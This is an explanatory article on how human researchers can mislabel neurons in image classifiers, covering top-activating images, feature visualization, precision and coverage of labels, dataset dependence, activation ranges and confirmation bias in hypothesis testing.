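# Human judgment pitfalls when certifying a neuron as encoding a concept

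## What does it mean to certify that a neuron encodes a concept?

Neuron labelling means naming one small component of a neural network after whatever it appears to respond to, such as a curve, a wheel or a dog's face. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network through its internal parts. Much of the classic work concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to a category such as "beagle" or "teapot". A researcher usually chooses a label by looking at pictures and noticing what they share. Certifying that a neuron encodes a concept means accepting such a label based on that human judgment.

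Other work builds on these labels. Someone who wants to know why a classifier confuses wolves with huskies may trace the error through units that earlier researchers labeled. If those labels are wrong, the explanation of the error will be wrong too.

### Units and activations

The classifiers in question are mostly convolutional networks. Such a network is a stack of layers, each of which computes numbers from the numbers in the layers before it. The first layer reads the pixels and the last gives a score for every category. A single neuron multiplies its inputs $h$ by a set of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

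$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets the weights. The network usually trains on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs, and the only goal is to predict each photograph's category correctly. Nobody assigns a neuron to dogs or curves, so if a neuron comes to respond to dogs, it does so as a by-product of training.

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so one set of weights yields a whole grid of outputs. That grid is a channel. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, treat each channel as one unit and average its outputs over all positions, which gives a single number per image:

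$$A_k(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} a_k(x)_{i,j}$$

Here $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid. A "unit" is either a single neuron or an averaged channel, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. Researchers say a unit "fires" when its activation is well above zero.

Many of the studies use the same network, GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, an essay that argues for studying networks unit by unit, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report edge and curve detectors in GoogLeNet's early layers and detectors for floppy ears or wheels in later ones. They concede that researchers disagree about whether such labels are right.

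### From pictures to a name

To label a unit, a researcher usually runs the network over a dataset, sorts the images by the unit's activation, and writes down what the top few have in common. These are the unit's top-activating images, and researchers call them natural exemplars when they serve as an explanation of the unit. Checking a label often repeats this inspection with other people. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) observe in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that perhaps the most common test is to show human raters highly activating inputs and ask whether the label describes them.

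The other source of pictures is feature visualization, which produces a synthetic image that activates the unit strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, gave the version that most later experiments use. The method starts from random noise. Because the network is differentiable, a program can compute for every pixel whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the activation, and by how much. It changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats:

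$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \nabla_x A_k(x_t)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and the procedure is called gradient ascent. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps for most of their images.

Without constraints, gradient ascent raises the activation but fills the image with fine-grained noise in which a person can make out very little. Researchers therefore add regularisers, constraints that push the result towards something natural-looking. One family penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image as it develops, which suppresses the noise but also some genuine edges. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random before each step (by up to 16 pixels, 5 degrees and 5 per cent in the 2017 recipe), so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. A third restricts the search to images that a separate model, trained on real photographs,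 can generate. This last family gives the most photographic results, but *Feature Visualization* notes that it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the model of real photographs.

The noise has a close relative in adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes the network answer wrongly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda: the altered copy can look identical to a human eye and still get a different label. Adversarial training is the standard defence. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average error, or loss $\mathcal{L}$, small on training images $x$ with correct labels $y$. Adversarial training asks for weights that keep the loss small after the worst permitted change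 $\delta$ to each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In practice, training alternates between searching for a change no larger than $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss as much as possible and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that searching in several steps rather than one produces networks that withstand attacks of the same kind, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still describes this min-max scheme as the dominant paradigm. A network trained this way is called an adversarially robust model. It is robust to small changes in pixel values, but not necessarily to the ways real photographs differ from one another.

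*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) makes an argument that bears on labelling neurons in robust models. People ignore tiny changes to pixels. A network that must ignore them too shares more of its insensitivities with human vision, which puts some pressure on it to rely on features that people would recognise. Feature visualizations of robust models are recognisable without any regulariser, at least in the layer just before the output, which is the one the paper examined. This doesn't show that a more recognisable picture gives a person a truer idea of the unit.

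### Four claims under one label

Take an invented case. A researcher sorts a dataset by the activation of unit 212, sees a dog's face in each of the nine images at the top, and labels the unit "dog face". She could mean any of four things:

1. *Presence.* When the unit fires strongly, the image shows a dog's face.
2. *Coverage.* When the image shows a dog's face, the unit fires strongly.
3. *Cause.* The dog's face makes the unit fire, and not something that tends to come along with dogs' faces.
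4. *Use.* Later layers of the network take the unit's output as a sign of a dog's face.

*Curve Detectors*, a long study of a few units in InceptionV1, draws a similar distinction. It says it is easy to show that a curve is present when a curve unit fires strongly. It treats as more contentious whether the curve causes the firing, whether the unit responds to all kinds of curves, and whether it responds only to curves.

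Presence comes in degrees, as the share of strongly activating images that show the concept, or P(concept | active). The nine images are direct evidence of presence, but only for those nine. Unit 212 may also fire strongly for the fronts of cars, with the cars starting at place fifteen in the ranking. Olah and colleagues describe a unit like this, called polysemantic, in InceptionV1. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they could find no visual feature common to the three.

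Coverage is the reverse conditional, P(active | concept), or how often the unit fires when the concept is present. Suppose unit 212 fires for brown, short-muzzled dogs facing the camera but stays near zero for a black poodle in profile. Its top nine images look the same as they would if it fired for every dog in the dataset, because the dogs it misses rank too low to be shown. Widening the label to "animal" leaves presence intact but makes coverage far worse, while narrowing it to "boxer seen from the front" may improve coverage and lower presence.

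Photographs make it hard to tell which feature causes a neuron to fire, because features such as a dog's face, its fur and the lawn behind it tend to appear together. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues point out that dog eyes usually appear with dog faces, so natural images make it hard to tell which of them a unit responds to. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* mentions a unit whose activation correlates best with cats and which seems to detect whiskers pointing left. In *Curve Detectors*, many of the images that most excite one curve unit are clocks, so someone who saw only those images could have named it a clock detector. *Feature Visualization* discusses a unit whose synthetic image, with eyes and a rounded outline, suggests the top of a dog's head. When the method had to produce several different images for that unit, some had no eyes, and fur texture looked like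 the better description. One photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

To find out what causes unit 212 to activate, the researcher has to change one part of the image and keep the rest the same, for example by covering the eyes but leaving the muzzle, or by pasting the face onto a sofa. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues judge causal understanding by whether someone can predict how such an intervention will change a unit's activation.

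Even a unit that passes all of these tests may do nothing for the classifier. If the later layers multiply the output of unit 212 by weights close to zero, a researcher can delete the unit without changing any photograph's category. Or the later weights may turn its output into evidence for "tennis ball", because dogs and tennis balls appear together in so many photographs. The label "dog face" would then correctly describe what activates the unit but mislead readers about how it affects the classification. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish input-based explanations, which describe what makes a unit fire, from output-based ones, and note that most existing explanations are input-based. Morcos and colleagues (2018) also suggest that units with easily understood features are less important to a network than others. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art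 Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) lists this suggestion among the reasons to doubt what appealing pictures of units show.

How much evidence a label needs therefore depends on which claim it makes. Olah and colleagues give seven lines of argument for curve detectors. They looked at feature visualizations and dataset images, and tested the units on artificial curves and rotated real ones. They also read the weights leading into the units, checked that the later units they feed detect things like circles and spirals, and set weights by hand to rebuild the detector. The check on later units provides evidence about how the network uses the detector, which top-activating images cannot show. For a dog head unit, where several of these tests become laborious, they consider a feature visualization together with dataset images "already quite a strong argument". They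 reason that the visualization establishes cause, since everything in the synthetic image is there because it raised the activation. This reasoning is weaker than it sounds, because the regularisers also shape the image. Borowski and colleagues object that an image at the extreme of a unit's range need not resemble what drives the unit at, say, 70 per cent of its maximum.

### Judging an explanation by prediction

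A picture of something like a dog's face is convincing, and for a long time researchers relied mostly on that to decide what a neuron encoded. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that evaluation in the field rested largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Among the experiments they proposed as replacements, two show the difference between finding an explanation convincing and knowing what the model will do. In one, people see two explanations and choose the better one, which measures what they find plausible. In the other, called forward simulation, people see an explanation and a new input and predict the model's output. They have to predict its actual output, including its mistakes, so knowing about dogs doesn't help them where the model gets dogs wrong.

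Borowski and colleagues say they were the first to apply the idea to units inside a network. Their method comes from psychophysics, which measures how people's judgments change as an experimenter varies the stimuli. In a trial on unit 212, a participant would see a set of reference images that explain the unit, either natural exemplars or feature visualizations, and two query images beside them. Both query images are ordinary photographs, but one activates the unit strongly and the other weakly. The participant picks the one she thinks activates it strongly and rates her confidence. This format is called a two-alternative forced choice, and guessing gives 50 per cent correct. The participant doesn't need to know anything about neural networks. In the 2021 experiments by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, the instructions referred only to images that a machine "favours".

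People may be right more than half the time without understanding, simply by picking the photograph with the clearer object. Both of these studies therefore include a condition with no reference images, and an explanation is judged by how much it improves on that baseline. The test must also not reveal the answer. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) points out that some explanations of whole-model decisions contain the model's output, so in forward simulation people can read the output instead of predicting it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) withholds the model's classification during testing for the same reason, and treats prediction as one of several abilities that make up understanding.

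*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) defines a unit's interpretability score as the share of correct choices. A high score means that people can tell images that activate the unit strongly from images that activate it weakly, within the range of activations the experimenter drew the queries from. The easiest version of the task draws them from the two ends of the activation ranking, where a rough idea of what the unit responds to is enough to choose correctly.

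The score also doesn't test the label, since participants never have to name anything. A participant may match the query to the references by their brown fur and be right every time about unit 212, whether the unit responds to faces or to fur. Her score would also be the same if no later layer used the unit, because the task only concerns the unit's activation.

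## What do a neuron's top-activating images leave out?

In a dataset of 50,000 photographs, a researcher who labels a unit from its top nine images ignores 99.98 per cent of its activations. Even if all nine images show the same concept, the label may be wrong, because they come from the very top of the unit's activation range.

### Two conditional probabilities

To put numbers on a label, a researcher picks a threshold and counts the unit as active on every image above it. She can then measure presence by the first of these shares and coverage by the second:

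$$P(\text{concept}\mid\text{active}) = \frac{\text{active images that show the concept}}{\text{all active images}}$$

$$P(\text{active}\mid\text{concept}) = \frac{\text{active images that show the concept}}{\text{all images that show the concept}}$$

The two conditional probabilities are unambiguous, but which one is called "precision" and which "recall" depends on what one treats as the prediction. If the unit's firing predicts that a photograph shows a dog, then P(concept | active) is precision. If the label "dog" predicts that the unit will fire, the same quantity is recall. Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall. Later in 2025, the same three researchers defined it as precision in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025). A reader who applies one paper's definition to the other will get the finding backwards.

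A toy example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows why a label needs both. Their dataset has six images, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An idealised "pets" unit fires on the first three and on nothing else. Four candidate labels then score as follows:

| Label | $P(\text{concept}\mid\text{active})$ | $P(\text{active}\mid\text{concept})$ |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
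| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

A rater who sees only the three active images will agree that each shows an animal and a pet, so both labels get a perfect score. The rater never sees the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which count against "animal". Showing raters only highly activating inputs therefore measures only the first column and favours labels that are too broad. Using only the second column favours labels that are too narrow. "Dog" and "cat" each get a perfect score there, because the unit fires on every dog and every cat.

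The too-broad error is easy to make with real units. If a unit fires only on flying birds, every top image shows a bird, and the label "bird" will look right until someone tests an image of a perched bird. Catching the error requires images that show the concept whether or not they activate the unit, and someone has to collect or make them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a way to do this for language models. It tests the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity through a larger set of units, in the hope that each will respond to one thing. The method collects 15 text snippets that activate a feature, has a language model write similar texts, and counts how many of those also activate the feature. Some features score low even though their activating examples are easy to interpret.

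### A unit that seems to detect lighthouses

The two shares can be far apart, as in this invented case. A dataset holds 50,000 photographs, 50 of which show lighthouses. A unit exceeds half its maximum activation on 500 photographs, and 40 of those show lighthouses. All nine of its top-activating images show lighthouses, so a researcher labels it "lighthouse".

Taking half the maximum as the threshold, P(active | concept) is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. P(concept | active) is 40 out of 500, or 8 per cent. The other 460 photographs that activate the unit show something else. Bayes' rule connects the two numbers:

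$$P(\text{concept}\mid\text{active}) = \frac{P(\text{active}\mid\text{concept})\,P(\text{concept})}{P(\text{active})} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.001}{0.01} = 0.08$$

P(concept) is the small factor because lighthouses are rare. The unit reaches the threshold on 460 photographs without a lighthouse, despite what sounds like excellent discrimination, because there are 49,950 such photographs and it stays below the threshold on just over 99 per cent of them.

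If the researcher had drawn nine photographs at random from the 500 active ones, she would have seen fewer than one lighthouse on average. She saw nine because she chose the photographs with the highest activations. She could defend the label by raising the threshold until only those nine count as active, which brings P(concept | active) to 100 per cent. But P(active | concept) then falls to 18 per cent, because 41 of the 50 lighthouses no longer count as active. No single threshold is correct, so a claim about either probability means little without the threshold.

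The unit carries information about lighthouses. A photograph that activates it is 80 times as likely to show a lighthouse as a random photograph. An accurate description would be "fires for most lighthouses, and for many other things", but nobody could infer the second half from the top nine images.

### Supposed object detectors in AlexNet

In 2015 Zhou and colleagues reported that networks trained on photographs contain many "object detectors". They called a unit an object detector if more than three quarters of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same thing. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined how such units respond to all the other images. They recorded 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified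 correctly.

They compared several measures of selectivity, meaning how strongly a unit prefers one category. The strictest requires every image of the category to activate the unit more than any image outside it, and no unit met it. A much more lenient one, class-conditional mean activation selectivity or CCMAS, compares the unit's average activation on category $A$ with its average on everything else:

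$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units scored above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, but only 14 had more than 90 per cent of their top 60 images in one category. High averages can arise without any clear preference because most units stay at or near zero for most photographs. One unit scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", but the most common category among its most activating images was "orangutan", at 14 per cent.

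Gale and colleagues preferred measures from signal detection, which count hits and false alarms over the whole dataset. Their clearest case is a unit for which 59 of the top 60 images show Monarch butterflies, which makes it a Monarch detector by the 2015 criterion. But the dataset has 1,241 Monarch photographs, so those 59 are about 5 per cent of them. The rest produce activations throughout the unit's range, including 72 that produce an activation of exactly zero.

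A lower threshold includes more Monarch photographs. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises informedness, which is the share of Monarchs above the threshold minus the share of all other photographs above it. For this unit the maximum is 0.82, so at least 82 per cent of Monarchs are above the threshold. By their count, though, more than 99 per cent of the images above it are not Monarchs.

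They call this last figure a false-alarm rate, which is misleading because the term usually means the share of non-Monarchs that pass. An informedness of 0.82 means that share cannot be much above 18 per cent. The 99 per cent is the share of photographs activating the unit that aren't Monarchs, or 1 − P(concept | active). It is high largely because the dataset has about 580 other photographs for each Monarch, just as the lighthouse unit scored 8 per cent because lighthouses were rare. The unit is a poor detector of Monarchs, but it is more likely to be active for a Monarch than for another photograph. Detection was also poor under a test that allows no errors, where the best unit in the study ranked only 8 per cent of its Monarchs above the first photograph of anything else.

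Recognisable synthetic images were no more reliable. Volunteers looked at a panel of 100 synthetic images for each unit and said whether the images had an object in common. For about 4 per cent of the units in the last convolutional layer, at least 80 per cent of viewers said yes. The names they gave matched the category of the unit's most activating photograph about a third of the time. For one unit, everyone saw dogs and the most activating photograph showed a retriever, but the category with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

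A unit might respond flawlessly to orange and black patterning and still look like a bad Monarch detector when judged by ImageNet's categories. Gale and colleagues hold a similar view. They think the unit labeled "Monarch butterfly" responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarch photographs. They also do not think there is a correct level of selectivity at which "object detector" becomes the right term. Even if the unit detects those features reliably, the label is still wrong.

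AlexNet was already old in 2020, so Gale and colleagues also examined units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16, another convolutional network, that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. Network Dissection is an automatic method that labels units by comparing where in an image they fire with where annotators have marked a concept. Gale and colleagues ran the units on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. No unit had more than 58 buses among its 100 most activating photographs, and several had none. For some of those with none, the example pictures published with the label do include a bus. Network Dissection had used its own annotated images, and switching to ImageNet was enough to remove the buses from the top of the ranking.

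### The same neuron in different datasets

A ranking can only include images that are in the dataset. If the pets example had no bear, monkey or flamingo, "animal" would tie with "pet" on both shares.

The best-known demonstration of this is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which studies a language model from 2018. BERT represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and the paper treats each number as a neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron began with a date and described a historical event. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only the Quora questions could reasonably have labelled the neuron "song titles".

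Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the neurons Bolukbasi and colleagues studied showed 2.5 distinct patterns each, on average, across four text collections. Two annotators looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set came from the top of a neuron's ranking or was drawn at random. Both found one in 80 per cent of the top-activating sets and 14 per cent of the random ones, so the top sentences did have something in common.

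How BERT arranges sentences explains much of this. It represents each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space, and the four collections occupy regions separate enough for a linear classifier to tell them apart. Within a region, sentences on similar topics lie close together, so the sentences furthest in some direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. Another collection occupies a different region, so the sentences furthest in the same direction there may share a different topic.

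Word counts support this account. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences of each collection into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. By chance, this would happen for 1.7 per cent of neuron and word pairs. It happened for 23 to 30 per cent of pairs in any single collection, but only 1.9 per cent kept a steady trend in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so some neurons do track the same thing across collections, but a reader can't identify them from the top ten sentences of one collection.

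Unusual sentences were also overrepresented among the top-ranked examples. The 1 per cent of Quora questions furthest from the others took 48 per cent of all the top-ten places. Excluding these outliers did not remove the illusion.

BERT is small and old by current standards, and Bolukbasi and colleagues left the test on images to others. Yan and colleagues have since studied a milder form of the problem in ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers. They resample the original dataset's images with replacement, run an automatic labelling method on the new dataset, and repeat this 100 times. A label is stable if the neuron gets it in nearly every run. Otherwise, they collect the neuron's labels, starting with the most frequent, until the set covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. The labels from Network Dissection were fairly stable. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text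 to propose labels, gave more varied and more abstract ones, including "fostering" and "bibliographic".

Their theory also gives an idea of how many images a label needs. For images sampled at random, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an estimate of either conditional probability is off by no more than

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of images that meet the condition: the active ones for P(concept | active), and the ones that show the concept for P(active | concept). In the lighthouse example, with $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the 500 active images fix P(concept | active) to within 6 percentage points. The 50 lighthouses fix P(active | concept) only to within 19, although the dataset has 50,000 photographs. If the researcher picks the best of 1,000 candidate labels, the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once, and the 19 points grow to 33. Nine active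 images drawn at random would leave a margin of 45 points. The formula doesn't cover the top nine at all, since they are not a random sample.

Resampling a dataset also doesn't show whether a label would hold on a different kind of dataset. Yan and colleagues warn that a neuron labeled as detecting lung opacity in chest X-rays might actually respond to a particular hospital's markings. If every opaque lung in the dataset comes from that hospital, resampling will return "lung opacity" every time. Separating the two explanations requires X-rays from other hospitals, which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a label on several datasets.

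### Below the top of the range

Even within a single dataset, the top images can omit a second concept that a unit responds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, reports that polysemantic units remain a standard finding. Suppose one in ten of a unit's top-activating images shows cars and the rest show dogs, in random order. The top nine will then include no cars 39 per cent of the time. If the cars rank just below the dogs, as they did for unit 212, the top nine will never include one.

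Whether this matters depends on how much the network uses the weaker activations. If only the peaks affect its output, a label for the peaks is good enough. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded, for each of 50,000 images, how much the network's accuracy and loss changed. They then asked what share of a unit's total effect came from the images that activated it most:

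| Images included | First layer | Last block of layers | All units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

A unit's average effect on its top 15 images is about nine times its average over all images. But more than 99 per cent of its total effect comes from other images, because the top 15 are so few. In the first layer the effect is spread almost evenly over all images, so the top images there deserve hardly any special attention. The measure adds up the size of every change, whether the unit helped or hurt, so it describes how much a unit influences the output, not how useful it is.

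Images further down the ranking can also look quite different. In the same network, unit 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower activations to dog-like animals. Someone who labelled it from its top images would write "skiing" and miss the dogs. Unit 140 responds to birds throughout, but to different kinds at different levels, so its top images suggest a label that is too narrow. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that people also have more trouble predicting a unit's behaviour when the images are less extreme.

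Automatic methods, like human inspection, have often considered only a neuron's strongest activations. Network Dissection and its early successors label a unit from the highest 0.5 per cent of its activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, sorted a unit's activations into several ranges and looked for the best label in each. The labels differed between ranges, and not every range had a meaningful one. They describe some activations as "unspecialized", with no link to any specific behaviour. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports a follow-up experiment that used the same method and blocked one range of activations at a time in the last layer before the classifier. If the network relied only on the strongest activations, blocking them should have changed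 its predictions much more than blocking the rest. The study concluded that the network uses activations of every size.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found that the different concepts of a polysemantic neuron in a language model often occupy separate activation ranges. A neuron's activations for each topic of news article formed a bell curve, and for the most topic-sensitive neurons these curves overlapped little. One neuron in a Llama model responded to business news near the middle of its distribution and to technology news with a business angle near the upper edge, so its strongest examples would have suggested the wrong label. Suppressing only the range that belonged to a concept disrupted other concepts less than suppressing the whole neuron, which is evidence that the ranges matter in the model's processing. In early layers, though, the curves overlapped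 heavily.

*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) disputes this separation, reporting that a neuron's concepts overlap across activation ranges and that examples become more uniform as activation rises. If that holds generally, a unit most appears to have a single meaning at the top of its range, and a researcher who inspects only the top will underestimate how mixed the rest is. In Haider and colleagues' business neuron, by contrast, the clearest examples are in the middle. The two studies use different models and different ways of grouping text, and neither establishes which pattern holds for image classifiers. In both accounts, however, examples from the top are unrepresentative of the rest.

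Newer labelling methods address parts of this problem. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) drops the assumption that each neuron encodes one concept and gives units in language models several descriptions where needed. For image classifiers, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) still starts from images that strongly activate a neuron, but treats the concept they suggest as a hypothesis and adds a separate step to verify it.

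## How does confirmation bias enter when people name a neuron?

A researcher who distrusts a unit's top nine images can look at more, but she usually has a label in mind by the time she chooses them. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to interpret new evidence as fitting it. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, note that psychologists have used the term for several habits. The two that matter most for naming neurons are choosing tests that are unlikely to count against a belief and explaining away results that do.

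### Wason's number task

Much of this research goes back to an experiment in Wason's (1960) *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by writing other sets of three numbers. For each set, they wrote why they chose it, and he told them only whether it followed the rule. They were to announce a rule once they felt highly confident of it.

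The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Many students guessed a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two", and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. These always got a yes, because any set that goes up by two is also increasing. A student who tries only such sets will never learn that her rule is wrong. To find out, she has to try a set that breaks her rule but fits the real one, such as 1, 2, 10. Trying 6, 4, 2 doesn't help, because it breaks both rules.

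Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced any. The six had tried eight sets on average before announcing, while the 22 had averaged fewer than four. Fifteen of the 22 hadn't tried any set that conflicted with a reason they had written down.

When Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set of numbers they tried still fitted that rule more than half the time. Some students only reworded the rule. One replaced "the central figure is the mean of the two external ones" with a rule that the third number is the second plus the difference between the first two, which picks out exactly the same sets. Still, the feedback helped many students, and someone naming a neuron has no experimenter to provide it. Of the 13 students who announced only one wrong rule, ten got the right one on their next attempt.

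### When looking for positives is reasonable

Klayman and Ha argue that the students' method, which they call the positive test strategy, is often a good one. People using it test a hypothesis on cases where they expect to find some property, or on cases already known to have it. It failed in this task because the real rule was broader than the rules that come to mind. If the real rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who guessed "goes up by two" could have tried 1, 3, 5 and learned at once that she was wrong.

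Their argument carries over to neurons if the property is "activates the unit" and the hypothesis is "the unit fires when, and only when, the image shows this concept". Suppose that the active images make up a small share $p$ of the dataset, and that the images showing the concept make up an equal share. Then there are exactly as many concept images that leave the unit inactive as there are active images without the concept. But the first group is hidden among few images and the second among many, so

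$$P(\text{inactive}\mid\text{concept}) = \frac{1-p}{p}\; P(\text{active}\mid\text{no concept})$$

If $p$ is 1 per cent, testing an image with the concept is 99 times as likely to produce a counterexample as testing an image without it.

The invented lighthouse unit shows the same advantage, although its two groups differ in size. Its dataset had 50,000 photographs, of which 50 showed lighthouses, 500 activated the unit, and 40 did both. Klayman and Ha distinguish four tests, which would refute "lighthouse" with these probabilities if the researcher picked photographs at random:

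| Test | She picks a photograph that | The label fails if | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive hypothesis test | shows a lighthouse | the unit is inactive | 20% |
| Negative hypothesis test | shows no lighthouse | the unit is active | 0.9% |
| Positive target test | activates the unit | it shows no lighthouse | 92% |
| Negative target test | leaves the unit inactive | it shows a lighthouse | 0.02% |

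Looking at images that activate a unit is a positive target test. It is by far the best of the four tests here, as long as the researcher picks randomly from all the images that activate the unit instead of taking the ones that activate it most.

A positive target test also can't refute a label that is too broad, even with random sampling. An example is "bird" for the unit that fires only on flying birds. Testing the unit on all kinds of bird pictures would refute that label. This is a positive hypothesis test, and it can't refute a label that is too narrow, which was the students' problem. The full positive test strategy includes both tests and can catch either error, but a researcher who only inspects top-activating images runs only the target test.

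### From first guess to label

Suppose another invented unit, number 87, fires for thin lines that spread out from a centre. Its top four images show bicycles from the side, so the researcher thinks "bicycle". First ideas tend to last. Of the 22 students who announced a wrong rule, 18 based it at least partly on the reason they had given for their first set. At this stage, any strongly activating image without a bicycle would refute the claim that the unit fires only for bicycles. The eleventh-ranked image, an umbrella seen from below, would do so, but she has looked at only the top four.

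Next she searches for more pictures of bicycles and finds 20, of which 18 activate the unit. This supports "bicycle" less than it seems to, because most bicycles have spokes, so "lines that spread out from a centre" predicts much the same result. Klayman and Ha describe a similar mistake in studies where people had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert. Many chose to ask what the stranger would do to liven up a party, a question that introverts and extroverts answer in much the same way. To separate her two labels, the researcher needs a picture for which they predict different results. A picture of a Ferris wheel has radiating lines but no bicycle, so if it activates the unit, "bicycle" is too narrow.

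She then has to explain the exceptions. One of the two bicycles that didn't activate the unit has solid disc wheels, so she attributes the failure to the unusual design. The umbrella that did activate it is on a city street, so she decides that the network has learned to associate streets with bicycles. Explanations like these are sometimes true, and they can be tested. If the street activates the unit, painting out the umbrella should leave the activation high. If the activation drops, the street was not the cause and the umbrella counts against the label. Confirmation bias enters when she accepts the explanation without this test and doesn't ask for a similar explanation of the 18 bicycles that activated the unit.

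After a few more exceptions, she changes the label to "wheel-like things". Broadening a label is sometimes right, and "bicycle" was too narrow, but the new label needs its own test because it also covers car tyres and perhaps dinner plates, which don't activate unit 87. She won't discover this by looking at more images that do activate it, since almost anything with lines spreading from a centre looks a bit like a wheel. The label is also so vague that she can decide whether a dinner plate is wheel-like after seeing its activation. She could prevent that by listing the images that count as wheel-like before she runs the network on them.

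A small change to the number task suggests another remedy. Klayman and Ha report that Tweney and colleagues (1980) labeled each set "DAX" if it followed the rule and "MED" if it didn't, instead of answering yes or no. Students were much more successful, although they tried even fewer sets that they expected to break the rule they had guessed. They treated DAX and MED as two things to explain and looked for positive examples of both. For unit 87, this would mean also trying to describe the round objects that leave it inactive.

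Automatic labelling doesn't necessarily avoid the first of these steps. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents MILAN, a system trained on human annotations of images to describe neurons. The paper warns that its descriptions are partial and potentially noisy, because each is based on a fixed number of representative inputs and people's annotations of such sets may be noisy.

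### Do people who judge explanations behave this way?

No controlled experiment seems to have tested for confirmation bias in people who name units, so the link between the number task and unit 87 is an inference. The closest direct evidence comes from an evaluation in *DECODE* (2026) of a tool for diagnosing faulty labels. Experts using the tool could see the examples that activate a feature and groups of similar labels proposed by several automatic methods. One expert looked at the proposed labels before the examples and then overrode three labels, which the paper attributes to anchoring, the tendency to be influenced by the first answer one sees. Two others formed their own hypotheses from the examples first and showed no such effect. The difference could have other causes, since there were so few experts and they chose their own order of working.

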